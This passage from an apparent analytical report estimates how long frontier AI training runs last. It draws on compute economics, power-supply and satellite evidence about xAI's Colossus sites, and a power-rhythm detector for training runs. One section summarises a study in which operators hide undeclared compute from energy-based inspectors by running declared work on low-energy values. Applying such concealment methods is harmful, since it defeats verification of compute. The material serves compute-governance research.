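The economic limit comes from Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*. They imagine a developer with a fixed budget who has to finish a model by a deadline *T* and can choose the start date *S*. The developer buys chips at the start and uses them until the deadline. If the amount of computing that a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate *g*, the total compute per dollar is

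*F*(*S*) = *H*₀ e^(*gS*) × (*T* − *S*)

where *H*₀ is the computing rate that a dollar buys at time zero. A later start means better chips but less time to use them. The best start date is the one at which a small delay no longer changes the total:

d*F*/d*S* = *H*₀ e^(*gS*) × [*g*(*T* − *S*) − 1] = 0

so that *T* − *S* = 1/*g*. The best length for the run is therefore 1/*g*.

Suppose that chips improve by 0.4% a day. A developer who waits one day before starting loses a day of training but makes each remaining day 0.4% more productive. With 400 days left, the improvement adds the equivalent of 1.6 days of training, so the developer should wait. With 100 days left, it adds only 0.4 of a day, so the developer should already have started. The gain and the loss are equal at 250 days, which is 1 divided by 0.004.

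Better algorithms have the same effect as better chips, provided that a developer has to choose its methods at the start. One can then count effective compute, in which an algorithm that needs half the computing for the same result counts as a doubling. Emberson and Edelman assume that algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year and hardware price-performance by a factor of 1.35. The formula needs continuous rates, which are the natural logarithms of these factors:

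*g* = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.10 + 0.30 = 1.40 per year

1/*g* ≈ 0.715 years ≈ 8.6 months

Accounting for the uncertainty in both rates, Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. No language model in its table took longer than 6.1 months to train, although Falcon-180B came close. OpenAI Five trained for longer than the central estimate, but OpenAI kept changing the system during training.

It would be a mistake to treat 8.6 months as a hard limit, because the curve is rather flat near its top. If *L* is the actual length and *L*\* the best one, the developer gets a fraction

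(*L* ÷ *L*\*) × e^(1 − *L*/*L*\*)

of the most effective compute that the budget could have bought. With *L*\* at 8.6 months, a year-long run still gets 94%. A run of 18 months gets 70%, and one of three months gets 67%. The argument gives developers good reason to avoid runs of two years. It gives them almost none to prefer nine months to twelve, and a developer with some other reason to train for only three months gives up about a third of what the money could have bought.

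### What else improves while the developer waits

Sevilla and colleagues calculated the best length under several assumptions, which give very different results:

| What improves over time | Best run length |
|---|---|
| Hardware | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and algorithms | 1.2 years |
| Hardware and budget | 9.1 months |
| Hardware, algorithms and budget, with chips added during the run | 10.2 months |
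| Hardware, algorithms and budget, with no chips added | 6.5 months |

These figures are based on a slower rate of algorithmic progress than the one Emberson and Edelman use. The rate comes from a study of computer vision that found a 44-fold improvement over seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year.

A developer whose spending is growing quickly can afford many more chips if it waits to start a run. Emberson and Edelman leave this out of their main estimate because, they argue, a developer can probably add newly bought chips to a run in progress with some engineering effort, and so need not wait. Recent runs support this, since Meta and Arcee both increased the number of chips partway through.

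But the 10.2-month case, which Sevilla and colleagues added in May 2026, shows that this reply only partly works. If only hardware and algorithms improve, the best length is 1.2 years, or between 14 and 15 months. A growing budget shortens it to 6.5 months if the number of chips is fixed, and to 10.2 months if the developer can add more. Adding chips reverses a little less than half of the reduction. The rest remains because the training method is still fixed at the start. When a cluster grows during a run, most of the computing happens late, so a developer who postpones the start loses relatively little computing and can use a better method for the whole run.

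With the newer rates for algorithms and hardware, and budgets growing as fast as they did in 2022, the same equation gives about 6.6 months. Emberson and Edelman's 8.6 months is therefore on the high side if spending is still growing that fast.

### How fast algorithms are improving

The algorithmic rate is the most influential number in the calculation and also the least certain. With hardware improving by a factor of 1.35 a year, the best length changes as follows:

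| Algorithmic improvement per year | Best run length |
|---|---|
| None | 3.3 years |
| 2 times | 12.1 months |
| 3 times | 8.6 months |
| 4 times | 7.1 months |
| 10 times | 4.6 months |
| 50 times | 2.8 months |

The factor of 3 is close to the result of Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which found that the compute needed for a given performance in pretraining halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a factor of 2.8 a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates about 3, but from the falling cost of running models rather than training them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about 4 in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

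More recent estimates are higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, Anson Ho's best guess is about 10× a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. He says the evidence is weak. The estimates he collected for pretraining range from 1.1× to 300× a year, and they rest on small sets of models whose compute is often a guess. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, has published an estimate at the high end. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how quickly the minimum compute needed to reach a given capability level has fallen.

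Taken at face value, Ho's guess would cut the longest sensible run to four and a half months, and MIRI's figure would cut it to less than three. But the argument depends on how much improvement a developer permanently misses by starting now, and neither figure quite measures that. A developer can still use much of the recent progress after starting a run. Ho thinks most of that progress may come from better data, which a developer can change mid-run, and developers can apply post-training advances after pretraining ends. MIRI's rate describes how efficiently a model can match a level that others have already reached, which may be easier than advancing the frontier, for instance when the later developer can train on an existing model's output.

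Developers can sometimes even improve the training method partway through a run. While training Trinity Large, Arcee developed a better way of mixing documents and introduced it before the last of three phases. It also installed newer software that made the run about 5% faster. The more a developer can improve a run in progress, the less it loses by starting early, and the longer the run can sensibly be. For a single pretraining run, a rate of around 3 or 4 therefore seems better than 10, even if progress as a whole is as fast as Ho believes.

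Progress also comes in bursts, whereas the formula assumes it is smooth. Cotra and colleagues found that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than in the years from 2022. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that on this measure GPT-5.2 was hardly better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. These figures reflect both better methods and more compute, so they cannot be converted into a value for *g*. But they suggest that the best run length could have been well over a year during the slow period and a few months during the fast one, though a developer would have had to foresee the change to make use of it.

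### Does anyone choose run lengths this way?

In 2023 a student project, with mentors from Epoch AI, compared the theory with 95 past runs. The longest had lasted six months, which fit every version of the limit except the shortest, then 5.4 months. The theory was much worse at explaining how developers make decisions. On average, the type of chip used was about two and a half years old and gave roughly half as much computing per dollar as the best available. If developers were trading time against better hardware, longer runs should tend to use chips that were worse value, but the project found no such relationship. People associated with EleutherAI, an open research group, said progress was too unpredictable to plan runs around.

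The project also objected to the theory itself, because new chips arrive only every year or two. Most runs are shorter than that, so delaying the start by a few weeks usually brings no better hardware. Sevilla and colleagues had anticipated this and expected stepwise progress to shift the best length by only a few months at times. A shift of that size matters when estimating the length of one run, but less for the broader claim that runs of several years make no sense.

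Chips also keep much of their value after a run, since the developer can use them for the next model or rent them out. The theory counts their full price against a single run, which makes short runs look more expensive than they are. If a developer could rent any number of chips for any period, it would do best to wait until just before the deadline and then train very briefly on an enormous cluster, but in practice only so many chips can usefully work together. Sevilla and colleagues accept that their model does not cover renting. Including it would favour shorter runs, however, so the upper limit on run length still holds.

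Finally, developers seldom have a fixed deadline, and they care about more than compute per dollar. Sevilla and colleagues reply that this doesn't matter much. Many companies start runs at different times, and the one that releases the largest model in a given quarter will tend to be the one whose run was closest to the best length, whether or not it planned this. That would be persuasive if companies had similar budgets and differed mainly in when they started. But their budgets are very unequal, and a company with several times as many chips as its rivals can have the largest model after a run of almost any length.

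Epoch AI has since conceded part of this point. It now thinks that developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. This account is more believable and explains why most known runs are so much shorter than the theoretical best. Epoch still expects a limit of about a year to hold while chips and algorithms keep improving at their recent pace. Sevilla and colleagues also point to the risk of committing a large budget when conditions may change and the technical difficulty of keeping a very large run going, both of which favor shorter runs.

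### A starting range

The best guess from this evidence is that a single pretraining run by a leading developer in late 2026 lasts three to four months, and a reasonable range is two to six months. These figures are a judgement, not a calculation. The upper end is there in case the trend towards longer runs has continued without outsiders seeing it. The lower end allows for runs like DeepSeek-V3's, and an even lower estimate makes sense for a developer that has just opened a cluster far larger than its last one. A nine-month run would be surprising, and a claim that a run lasted more than 14 months would need strong evidence.

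This prior is weak. The top of the range is three times the bottom, so the prior alone leaves a threefold uncertainty in any compute estimate. It is mainly useful for catching mistakes. If other evidence seems to show that a run lasted a year, the observer should first check whether the evidence concerns a single run, because the prior is much less informative about chained runs.

The economic argument for limiting the length of a run depends on what a developer loses by committing early. It does not limit a chain of runs, because the developer can move to newer chips, better data and a better post-training method each time it resumes from a checkpoint. It can even change the model's size, as Meituan did when it built the starting point for LongCat-Flash from a checkpoint of a model half as large. Competition does not limit a chain either, because the developer can release a model after each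 run. Published run lengths don't show how long a chain can sensibly be, since they mostly describe single pretraining runs.

A developer could therefore train the same model for a year and a half, in five runs of three to four months each, and every run would be consistent with both the recorded run lengths and the theory of how long a run can sensibly be.

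## What a site's power supply and electricity use show about dates

A given number of chips cannot have trained a model at a site before the site could power them all, whatever the developer has announced. The date the site first had enough power is the firmest physical limit on a run's start that outsiders can find, but it applies only to that site, since a run can begin on rented chips elsewhere and move there later. Training may also begin well after the power arrives, because a new cluster needs testing.

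### Colossus and Grok 3

xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis is a good test of this limit, because Elon Musk, the company's founder, announced dates that outsiders could compare with the power supply. In a post of 22 July 2024, which Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk fires up ‘the most powerful AI cluster in the world’* (2024) reproduced, he wrote that training had started at about 4:20 that morning with 100,000 H100s.

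xAI's site did not have enough power for 100,000 H100s. Dylan Patel, head of the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that they needed around 155 megawatts. He at first counted only 7 megawatts from the grid, enough for about 4,000 chips, but then found 14 mobile gas generators in satellite images, each able to supply 2.5 megawatts. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk powers new 'World's Fastest AI Data Center'* (2024) added these 35 megawatts to a grid supply of 8 megawatts, for a total of 43, enough for about 32,000 H100s if xAI limited the power of each chip.

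Even 32,000 may be too high, since at 155 megawatts per 100,000 chips, 43 megawatts would run about 28,000 without power limits. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, a page in the institute's data centre database, dates the first 25,000 to 11 August. Data Center Dynamics (2024) doubted that training had begun in July, since debugging a new cluster takes time. Musk's date could still be right for part of the site. According to Lockwood, who keeps online notes on the cluster, it has four halls of 25,000 chips, and xAI could have started work in one before it could power the others.

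On 2 September, Musk announced that the full cluster of 100,000 chips had come online over the weekend, according to *Elon Musk’s just fired up Colossus* (Hetzner, 2024). The known power supply does not quite support this either. The regional power authority could have added 50 megawatts in August at the earliest, bringing the total to 93, enough for about 60,000 chips. The other 40,000 would have needed about 60 megawatts that outsiders had not counted. xAI did install many gas turbines, and aerial images showed 35 in March 2025, according to the civil rights organisation NAACP, but the images do not show when they arrived. Epoch AI's database gives the computing equipment 139 megawatts on 2 September. However, its figures for August, September and the following February all work out at about 1,400 watts per chip, so Epoch AI probably calculated the power from the number of chips, in which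 case the figure is not an independent check on Musk's claim.

The end of the run is less disputed. Shilov, in *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon*, quotes Musk's post that pretraining was complete "with 10X more compute than Grok 2". Junge, in *Some Grok 3 Launch Highlights*, dates the completion to early January 2025. If it was 3 January, pretraining lasted 165 days from 22 July, or 123 days from 2 September. Epoch AI lists 90 days. An unbroken run of that length would have started on 5 October, a month after the whole cluster came online. Alternatively, the 90 days could be active training time within a longer period.

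The choice of start date affects the compute less than these spans suggest, because the number of chips was growing. The table counts chip-days (one chip working for one day). The last column gives the utilisation each version of the run would need to reach Epoch AI's 3.5e26 FLOP, assuming 16-bit numbers.

| Assumed run, ending on 3 January 2025 | Days | Chip-days (millions) | Utilisation needed |
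|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 chips from 22 July | 165 | 16.5 | 25% |
| 32,000 chips from 22 July, 100,000 from 2 September | 165 | 13.6 | 30% |
| 100,000 chips from 2 September | 123 | 12.3 | 33% |
| 100,000 chips from 2 September, 200,000 from 3 December | 123 | 15.4 | 27% |
| 100,000 chips from 5 October | 90 | 9.0 | 46% |

Multiplying the final number of chips by the longest span, 165 days, gives 16.5 million chip-days, a fifth more than the July power supply allowed. The 42 days before 2 September make up a quarter of that span but only a tenth of its computing. An analyst who can't decide between Musk's two dates can therefore still estimate the compute fairly well.

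Chips that arrived late matter more. xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* reports that the company built Colossus in 122 days and then doubled it to 200,000 chips in 92. Counted from 2 September, the doubling was complete on 3 December, a month before pretraining ended. Epoch AI dates it to 17 February 2025, the day xAI released Grok 3, when Musk reported jobs on more than 150,000 chips. If xAI did use all 200,000 from 3 December, the added chips contributed 3.1 million chip-days in the last month, more than twice as many as the site could have supplied in the six weeks before 2 September. (The table counts the newer H200 chips as H100s, as Epoch AI does.)

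Epoch AI's compute figure does not show which row is right, because three of the five rows imply a utilisation within the usual 30–50% and the other two imply one only slightly below that range. Musk's comparison with Grok 2 does not help much either, because it gives a number of days only if one knows how long Grok 2 took to train. Hetzner reports that Grok 2 trained on around 15,000 H100s, and ten times the compute on 6.7 times as many chips would take 1.5 times as long at the same efficiency.

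A limit on power sets a minimum length for a run of known compute, as well as an earliest start. At 40% utilisation, 32,000 chips would take 320 days to perform 3.5e26 FLOP. If the compute estimate is roughly right, xAI must have obtained much more power between July and January, or done much of the training elsewhere.

Grok 3's training may also have begun before Colossus had any power. Data Center Dynamics reported that xAI was renting about 16,000 H100s from Oracle at the time. There is no sign that the run started on those chips, but if it had started there 60 days earlier, its total compute would have been at most about a tenth higher.

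### What the load shows once a site runs

Once a site has power, its pattern of electricity use depends on whether it is training a model or serving one to users. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes training as work that keeps thousands of chips near their rated power for several days to several months. Hourly averages smooth out the brief dips in power, so demand looks roughly as steady as a large factory's. When a site serves users, demand follows their activity through the day and the week.

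Someone with hourly readings could therefore look for the day the daily cycle in electricity use flattened out and the day it returned. This should work reasonably well at a site that does one thing at a time, but few sites do. Chaudhary, Bera and colleagues (2026), in *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers*, model a site as a changing population of jobs that arrive, occupy some of the machines for hours or days, and leave. Staff submit more jobs during working hours, so the number of busy machines rises during the day and falls overnight. A site that only trains models can therefore have a daily cycle too.

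A plateau is also weaker evidence of a single large run than it appears. Chaudhary and colleagues tested their model against a simulated 10-megawatt facility. The facility's peak power was 2.6 times its average when a fifth of its machines were occupied, but only 1.24 times when four-fifths were occupied and about three-quarters of the jobs had to queue. When there is a queue, the next job takes over the chips as soon as one finishes, so the load hardly changes. Work that no user is waiting for, such as generating training data or processing a large archive of documents, can also fill the quiet hours.

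A rise in the load could mark the start of a run. It could also mean that the developer has connected more chips, or that a newly released model has attracted users, in which case the daily wave should grow as well. Hot weather also raises the load without any extra computing. Chaudhary and colleagues assume that cooling accounts for 35% of a site's load and needs a quarter more power when the air is 12°C warmer. On those assumptions, 12°C of warming would raise the total load by about 9%. Comparing the load with local temperatures would reveal this effect.

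A fall in electricity use is just as ambiguous. The run may have ended, failed or moved to another site, or the chips may have kept working while the site stopped taking electricity from the grid. Mughees and colleagues describe a transmission line fault in northern Virginia on 10 July 2024 that led many data centres to switch to their backup supplies, cutting grid demand by about 1,500 megawatts. A similar fault in July 2026 cut demand by more than 3,000 megawatts. In each case, a grid meter at an affected site would have recorded a gap even if training never paused.

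When a developer generates its own electricity, the grid meter can leave most of the site's load unmeasured all the time. In July 2024, Colossus could use 43 megawatts but the grid could supply at most 8, so a utility relying on its own meter would have seen less than a fifth of that capacity.

The end of pretraining is particularly hard to see, since the developer usually has other work for the chips. Junge notes that Grok 3 went on improving daily after pretraining ended. Post-training, experiments and the next model can all occupy a cluster. According to Epoch AI, final training runs account for only a small fraction of spending on research computing. The start and end of a plateau therefore show when the site was busy, but a run may have started later and ended earlier.

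Low readings are more informative than high ones. Mughees and colleagues put the power draw of idle chips at 20–25% of full load. A site that stays near that level for a week cannot be training a model on most of its chips, unless it has switched to its own generators. Suppose a site was nearly idle until 10 March, ran at a steady high load until 20 July and then fell back to idle. Any run that used the whole site in that period lasted at most 132 days, but it may have lasted only 60, with other work before and after.

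### Who can see the power supply and the load

Utilities have the best records. Parshall reports that around 85% of commercial meters in the United States are smart meters that record every 15 minutes or every hour, which would be enough to date a sudden change in a site's load to within an hour. Utilities have already used such records to find unusual customers. Sacramento's municipal utility listed customers who used more than 3.8 kilowatts on average and gave the lists to the police. In 2018 a utility in Chelan County, Washington, found cryptocurrency mines in people's homes by looking for sustained jumps in use. Neither utility was trying to date a training run, but the same records could show when a large data centre's load rose.

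Outsiders rarely get these readings. Chaudhary and colleagues had to test their model against a simulation because they had no metered grid data from an operating AI data centre. Parshall notes that collecting data from customers' meters raises legal and privacy concerns in some places. Grid operators can see large disturbances, such as those in Virginia, within seconds. Fast enough measurements may also show the second-by-second changes in power use during training, which hourly readings cannot show.

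Anyone can buy satellite images, and some are free. They show how much power a site could use, but not how much it is using. Epoch AI measures the chillers and cooling towers outside a building, works out how much heat they could remove, and infers how much power the building could use. It then compares this estimate with permits and company statements. The estimate is rough. For Colossus, the method gives between 200 and 500 megawatts, against a published capacity of 300, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

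The dates are also rough, because good images are infrequent. The 2025 and 2026 entries in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, which covers xAI's second Memphis site, are between 41 and 86 days apart once the cooling equipment appears. The page lists the power of the site's computing equipment as 239 megawatts on 13 January 2026 and 490 on 6 April. The increase could have come at almost any time in those 83 days. An analyst estimating the earliest possible start of a run that needed the extra power should use the date of the last image that shows the equipment unfinished, because the site may have begun using it weeks before the first image that shows it complete.

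Even rough dates are enough to catch a large exaggeration. On 17 January 2026, Musk said that Colossus 2 was operational as the world's first gigawatt training cluster. Tom's Hardware reported that satellite images showed only about 350 megawatts of cooling. Epoch AI's figures imply that the whole site, including cooling and electrical losses, passed a gigawatt between April and June. An analyst who believed Musk would have overestimated the power available to any run that began in January by a factor of nearly three.

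Other companies' announcements can be just as premature. In April 2025 the data centre company Khazna announced that the steel structures at its site in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, were complete. The Federation of American Scientists found that the foundations were unfinished in an image from earlier that month, and that the steel was only nearing completion in August.

A site's capacity can also fall temporarily. In September 2025 Epoch AI saw that xAI had removed some of the chillers at the first Colossus site before their replacements were ready, and cut its estimate of the site's capacity from 276,000 H100-equivalents to 209,000. Epoch AI restored the higher figure in November. A run on that site in October may have had a quarter fewer chips than one would assume from xAI's purchases.

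Satellite images are of little help after construction ends. The Federation of American Scientists observes that a working data centre changes little on the outside, and that cars in the car park show only that staff are there. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to use all the computing capacity at Colossus 1. Epoch AI assumes that the company had taken over by 1 June, but an image from 15 June shows no major change since February, apart from some solar panels. If a change of developer leaves no visible trace, the start or end of a single run will not leave one either. Colossus 2 has three users, Anthropic, xAI and the coding company Cursor, so even a perfect record of its total load would combine the electricity use of all three.

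Thermal cameras come closer to measuring use, because a turbine is hot when it is generating electricity. In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, which objected to pollution from Colossus, paid for a flight over the site. The images showed 33 of the 35 turbines giving off heat, according to DeSmog's *xAI Data Center Emits Plumes of Pollution, New Video Shows* (2025). According to PC Gamer's *Musk's Colossus data center for Grok*, the mayor of Memphis had claimed that only 15 were on. The images show that his figure was wrong at the time of the flight, but not how many turbines were running even a day earlier. Grok 3's pretraining had ended three months before the flight, so the site still needed a lot of power after the run was over.

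Thermal images can also give a rough figure for power. In late January 2026, journalists flew a thermal camera drone over xAI's gas plant for Colossus 2 in Southaven, Mississippi. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* reports that 15 of the 27 turbines were running. The Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *xAI operated dozens of unpermitted gas turbines in vulnerable communities* puts the whole plant at nearly 500 megawatts. If the turbines were equally large, 15 could supply about 280 megawatts. Colossus 2 would have needed about 310 megawatts at full load, based on Epoch AI's figure of 239 megawatts for computing equipment and its usual allowance of 30% for everything else. The site was therefore probably busy that day, but thermal images of turbines can't show whether the chips were training a model or answering Grok users' questions.

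Official records on the turbines cover longer periods in less detail. Floodlight obtained public records showing that xAI had used 18 of the Southaven turbines since at least November 2025. This dates the plant's use to within about a month and fits Epoch AI's view that the first part of Colossus 2 came online in October. But such records depend on how the equipment is regulated. Mississippi treated the turbines as mobile units that needed no permit for a temporary period, because they stood on trailers. A developer in a hurry is likely to rely on temporary generators, so records may be scarcest for a site's first months, when an analyst most needs to know how much power it had.

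### From total energy to computation

Sometimes an outsider may learn only how much electricity a site used in total over some period. If every operation took the same energy, dividing one number by the other would give the amount of computing. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, show why this does not work. They divide a chip's energy use into two parts:

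energy used = (energy per operation × number of operations) + overhead

A meter measures only total electricity use, and the energy per operation varies with the number format, the values being multiplied, how far the data travels and the chip's voltage. On NVIDIA's A100, an older training chip, Kimpson and colleagues measured between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation with 16-bit numbers alone. The same reading could therefore come from one amount of computing or from about twice as much, even with a perfect meter and a known overhead.

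An operator can exploit this by running its declared work on values that need little energy and using the energy saved for undeclared work. An inspector who checks only the total cannot tell this from a fully declared run on values that need more energy. Kimpson and colleagues tried the method on an A100 and hid work equal to 41% of what the chip could have done in the same time. They calculate an upper limit of 116%, which is above 100% because the hidden work can use the faster 8-bit format. The limit falls to 5.9% if the inspector knows the chip's operating conditions, repeats the declared work on other hardware and assumes that the hidden work is of a particular kind. The experiments covered only individual chips of one type, and a whole site has more places to hide work.

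The problem is easier when a developer is not trying to deceive anyone, because analysts can use typical figures. Epoch AI estimated that xAI used 246 million H100-hours to train Grok 4, and converted this to about 310 gigawatt-hours of energy. The conversion assumed that average power draw was three-quarters of the maximum and allowed for other equipment, cooling and electrical losses.

The calculation also works in reverse. An outsider who knew that a run had used 310 gigawatt-hours could infer about 246 million H100-hours, provided that the total included no other work. That would be valuable for estimating compute, but it would not show how long the run lasted, because the same energy would power 100,000 H100s for 103 days or 200,000 for 51. Monthly totals would distinguish the two, since the smaller cluster would use about 90 gigawatt-hours in 30 days and the larger one about 180.

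## Recognising training by the rhythm of its power draw

Hourly power readings can show that a site is busy, but seldom what it is doing. Several readings a second may help identify training, because a large training run makes a site's power draw rise and fall in a steady rhythm, often about once a second, and serving users generally does not. A utility or an inspector with a fast enough meter could in principle record when that rhythm starts, pauses and ends. This would date each event to within minutes, whereas satellite images leave weeks of uncertainty.

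### Why the power rises and falls

The rhythm comes from the way many chips train one model. In each training step, or iteration, every group of chips takes a different share of the data, runs the model on it and calculates how the parameters should change to reduce the errors. This takes heavy arithmetic, so the chips draw close to full power. The groups then combine their results over the network so every copy of the model receives the same update. Much of the hardware waits during this exchange, so power falls. Chaudhary and colleagues point out that no chip can start the next step until all of them have finished the current one, so the whole cluster speeds up and slows down together.

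This synchronisation matters more than the size of the dip in any one chip. If 100,000 H100s, each drawing 700 watts, all cut their power by 30% during the same part of every cycle, the site's load falls by 21 megawatts each time. If the chips dip at unrelated moments instead, the dips mostly average out and the total varies by only tens of kilowatts.

The 30% is the average dip in a model of training load from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025), which is based on published measurements. In that model, computing fills 55–80% of each cycle, and the iteration cadence, the rate at which the cycle repeats, is 0.5–1.5 hertz (Hz, or cycles per second). Fine-tuning runs, which adapt a finished AI model with a smaller set of data, have a slower cadence of 0.3–0.7 Hz and deeper dips.

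Other estimates of the dip are larger. Jensen and colleagues estimate that an H100's power draw dips by 80%, so a job on 50,000 chips might swing between 35 and 7 megawatts. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues, 2026) models a site that swings between 50% and 100% of its rated load, and cites reports of swings down to 10%. The depth of the dip probably depends on how much the software can overlap communication with computing, which varies between developers.

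The cadence also varies, and not every run repeats about once a second. Krajacic and colleagues put the range at 0.05–1 Hz, and a power trace that Jensen and colleagues used for testing repeated every 22 seconds. The 1.2 million scheduled steps of Llama 3.1 405B, spread over 78 days on the full cluster, took between five and six seconds each on average, or less than 0.2 Hz.

Checkpoints add longer dips, because the chips stop computing during the save. In *AI Load Dynamics*, Li and Li (2025) trained a small model on a single chip, and the chip's current fell from near its peak to almost idle within milliseconds of a checkpoint. On a cluster of 2,336 A100s, power fell from about 0.45 megawatts to below 0.3, according to measurements cited by Ma, Sheng and colleagues (2026) in *Reshaping Checkpoint-Induced Power Variations Through Inference Workload Scheduling*. Such dips last tens of seconds,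 according to Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026). Ma and colleagues assume 90 to 150 seconds in their simulations.

A fault can look much like a checkpoint at first, but the dip in power lasts longer if the job has to restart. Unlike faults, checkpoints tend to come at regular intervals, so a fast rhythm with longer dips every twenty minutes, say, would be better evidence of training than the fast rhythm alone.

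### How serving users differs

A single chip's power draw can swing as sharply when it serves users as when it trains a model. When Li and Li sent requests to a model, the chip's current rose from its resting level to near its peak in under 200 milliseconds, and after a request it could fall by 80–90% of the peak in less than a second. Serving and training look different only when many chips share a meter. Users' requests arrive at unrelated times and take different amounts of work, so some chips speed up while others slow down. The serving software also adds and removes requests at every step, so even one group of chips doesn't settle into a fixed cycle. Krajacic and colleagues add that serving usually involves smaller groups of synchronised machines, which makes the swings smaller.

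### What grid operators have measured

*Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) describes a year of fast measurements by Dominion, the main utility in northern Virginia's data centre region. They showed power swings at about 0.40 Hz, or one every two and a half seconds. Engineers first took the swings for a grid stability problem, but longer analysis traced them to the computing load. This is the best public evidence that a meter outside a data centre can pick up a training-like rhythm, although the review does not identify the jobs that produced it.

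The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, measured rapid power changes in a 50-megawatt block of a 200-megawatt training site. *Privacy-Preserving Coordinated Operation of Power Grids and AI Data Centers* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites the fastest as 1.9 times full load per second, lasting about a quarter of a second. If "full load" refers to the block, its power changed by nearly 24 megawatts in that time. NERC has also warned that a large site's demand may fall by 300 megawatts in moments and then climb back as quickly, according to E&E News' *AI power demand creates ‘high likelihood, high impact’ grid risks*.

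These measurements show that the swings exist, but not how reliably an outsider could recognise them. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted that no published study had worked out how often a power-based detector would raise a false alarm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, released by Kimpson and colleagues that October, gives a false-alarm rate for simulated sites.

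### The simulated site

Kimpson and colleagues simulate a site where one dominant job accounts for 90% of the peak power and eight small jobs run in the background, four of them training and four fine-tuning. The dominant job is a training run in half of the tests and serves users in the other half. The detector therefore has to pick out a large training run at a site where small ones are always present.

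The training load follows Ko and Zhu's model, except that its average cadence drifts. Ko and Zhu let the length of each step vary at random by about 10% but keep the average cadence constant. Real cadences wander because every step waits for the slowest chip. An overheating chip or a congested network link can slow a whole run by tens of percent for tens of seconds to hours, and temperature changes shift the speed by another 1–2% over a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore make the cadence drift away from its starting value and gradually return. The standard deviation of this drift ranges from zero to 1.5 Hz, which equals the fastest cadence in the model.

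Ko and Zhu had no model of serving, so Kimpson and colleagues built one. It combines a steady base load, irregular fluctuations at all frequencies between 0.1 and 4 Hz, and brief bursts as new requests arrive. They deliberately made it so noisy that the serving load fluctuates more than the training load in the frequency range the detector searches, but its fluctuations are not concentrated at one frequency.

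### Following a rhythm that drifts

The detector borrows a technique that sonar operators and gravitational-wave astronomers use to find faint tones of changing pitch. It cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. In each frame it measures how strongly the power varies at each of 23 frequencies, spaced 0.0625 Hz apart between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz. It then looks for a path through the frames, with one frequency in each, that stays on a strong signal without jumping about. The score of the best path is

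*V* = (1 ÷ *N*) × max [ Σ *L*(*j*, *k*ⱼ) − λ × Σ |*k*ⱼ − *k*ⱼ₋₁| ]

Here *N* is the number of frames, and *k*ⱼ is the position, from 1 to 23, of the path's frequency in frame *j*. The contrast, *L*, is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the strength at that frequency to the median strength of all 23 frequencies in the same frame. A frequency of median strength has a contrast of 0, and one 20 times as strong has a contrast of about 3. Because each frame has its own median, a general rise in the site's load is not mistaken for a rhythm.

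The second sum penalises movement. It counts the positions that the path moves from each frame to the next, and λ, which Kimpson and colleagues set at 1, is the penalty per position. A path can thus follow a drifting cadence if the signal is strong enough to outweigh the penalty. "Max" means that the score is that of the best possible path. There are about 10⁴⁹ possible paths, but the Viterbi algorithm, after which the tracker is named, finds the best one in fewer than 20,000 comparisons, because it works forward frame by frame and keeps only the best path to each frequency. Dividing by *N* gives the average per frame.

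A steady signal 20 times as strong as the median would score 3.0. If its frequency moved by one position in every second frame, the penalty would average about 0.5 and the score would be about 2.5. The tracker always returns a best path, even for serving, but that path scores poorly. It scored 0.73 in the example that Kimpson and colleagues show. They set the threshold at about 0.91, which only 1% of simulated traces without a large run exceeded.

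At that false-alarm rate, the tracker detected every training run when the cadence drifted by up to 0.4 Hz, 99% at 0.8 Hz and 96% at 1.5 Hz. An idealised test given the exact statistical properties of both kinds of simulated load detected every run, so a better detector could gain at most four percentage points.

Tests that look for a single fixed frequency did much worse. One compares the highest peak in the spectrum with the median, using 51-second segments. It detected 98% of runs when the cadence didn't drift, but only 59% when it drifted by 0.1 Hz and 23% at 0.4 Hz, because a drifting signal spreads over many frequencies instead of forming a sharp peak. The other test requires the cycle to stay regular for the whole five minutes. It never detected more than 3% of runs, because even the ordinary variation between steps made the cycle too irregular.

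The 1% false-alarm rate is approximate. Each of these comparisons used 200 traces without a large run, so the threshold allowed two false alarms. With so few, the true rate could easily be as low as 0.3% or as high as 3.6%, even for a real site that behaved exactly like the simulation.

### The meter it takes

Detection stayed above 90% with a meter that took at least two readings a second and averaged each over half a second or less, so the tracker does not need an exotic instrument. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Averaging over a full second was just as harmful, however many readings the meter took, because each average covered a whole one-second cycle and the rise and fall cancelled out. A smart meter that records every 15 minutes cannot detect the cycles, because it averages over hundreds of them.

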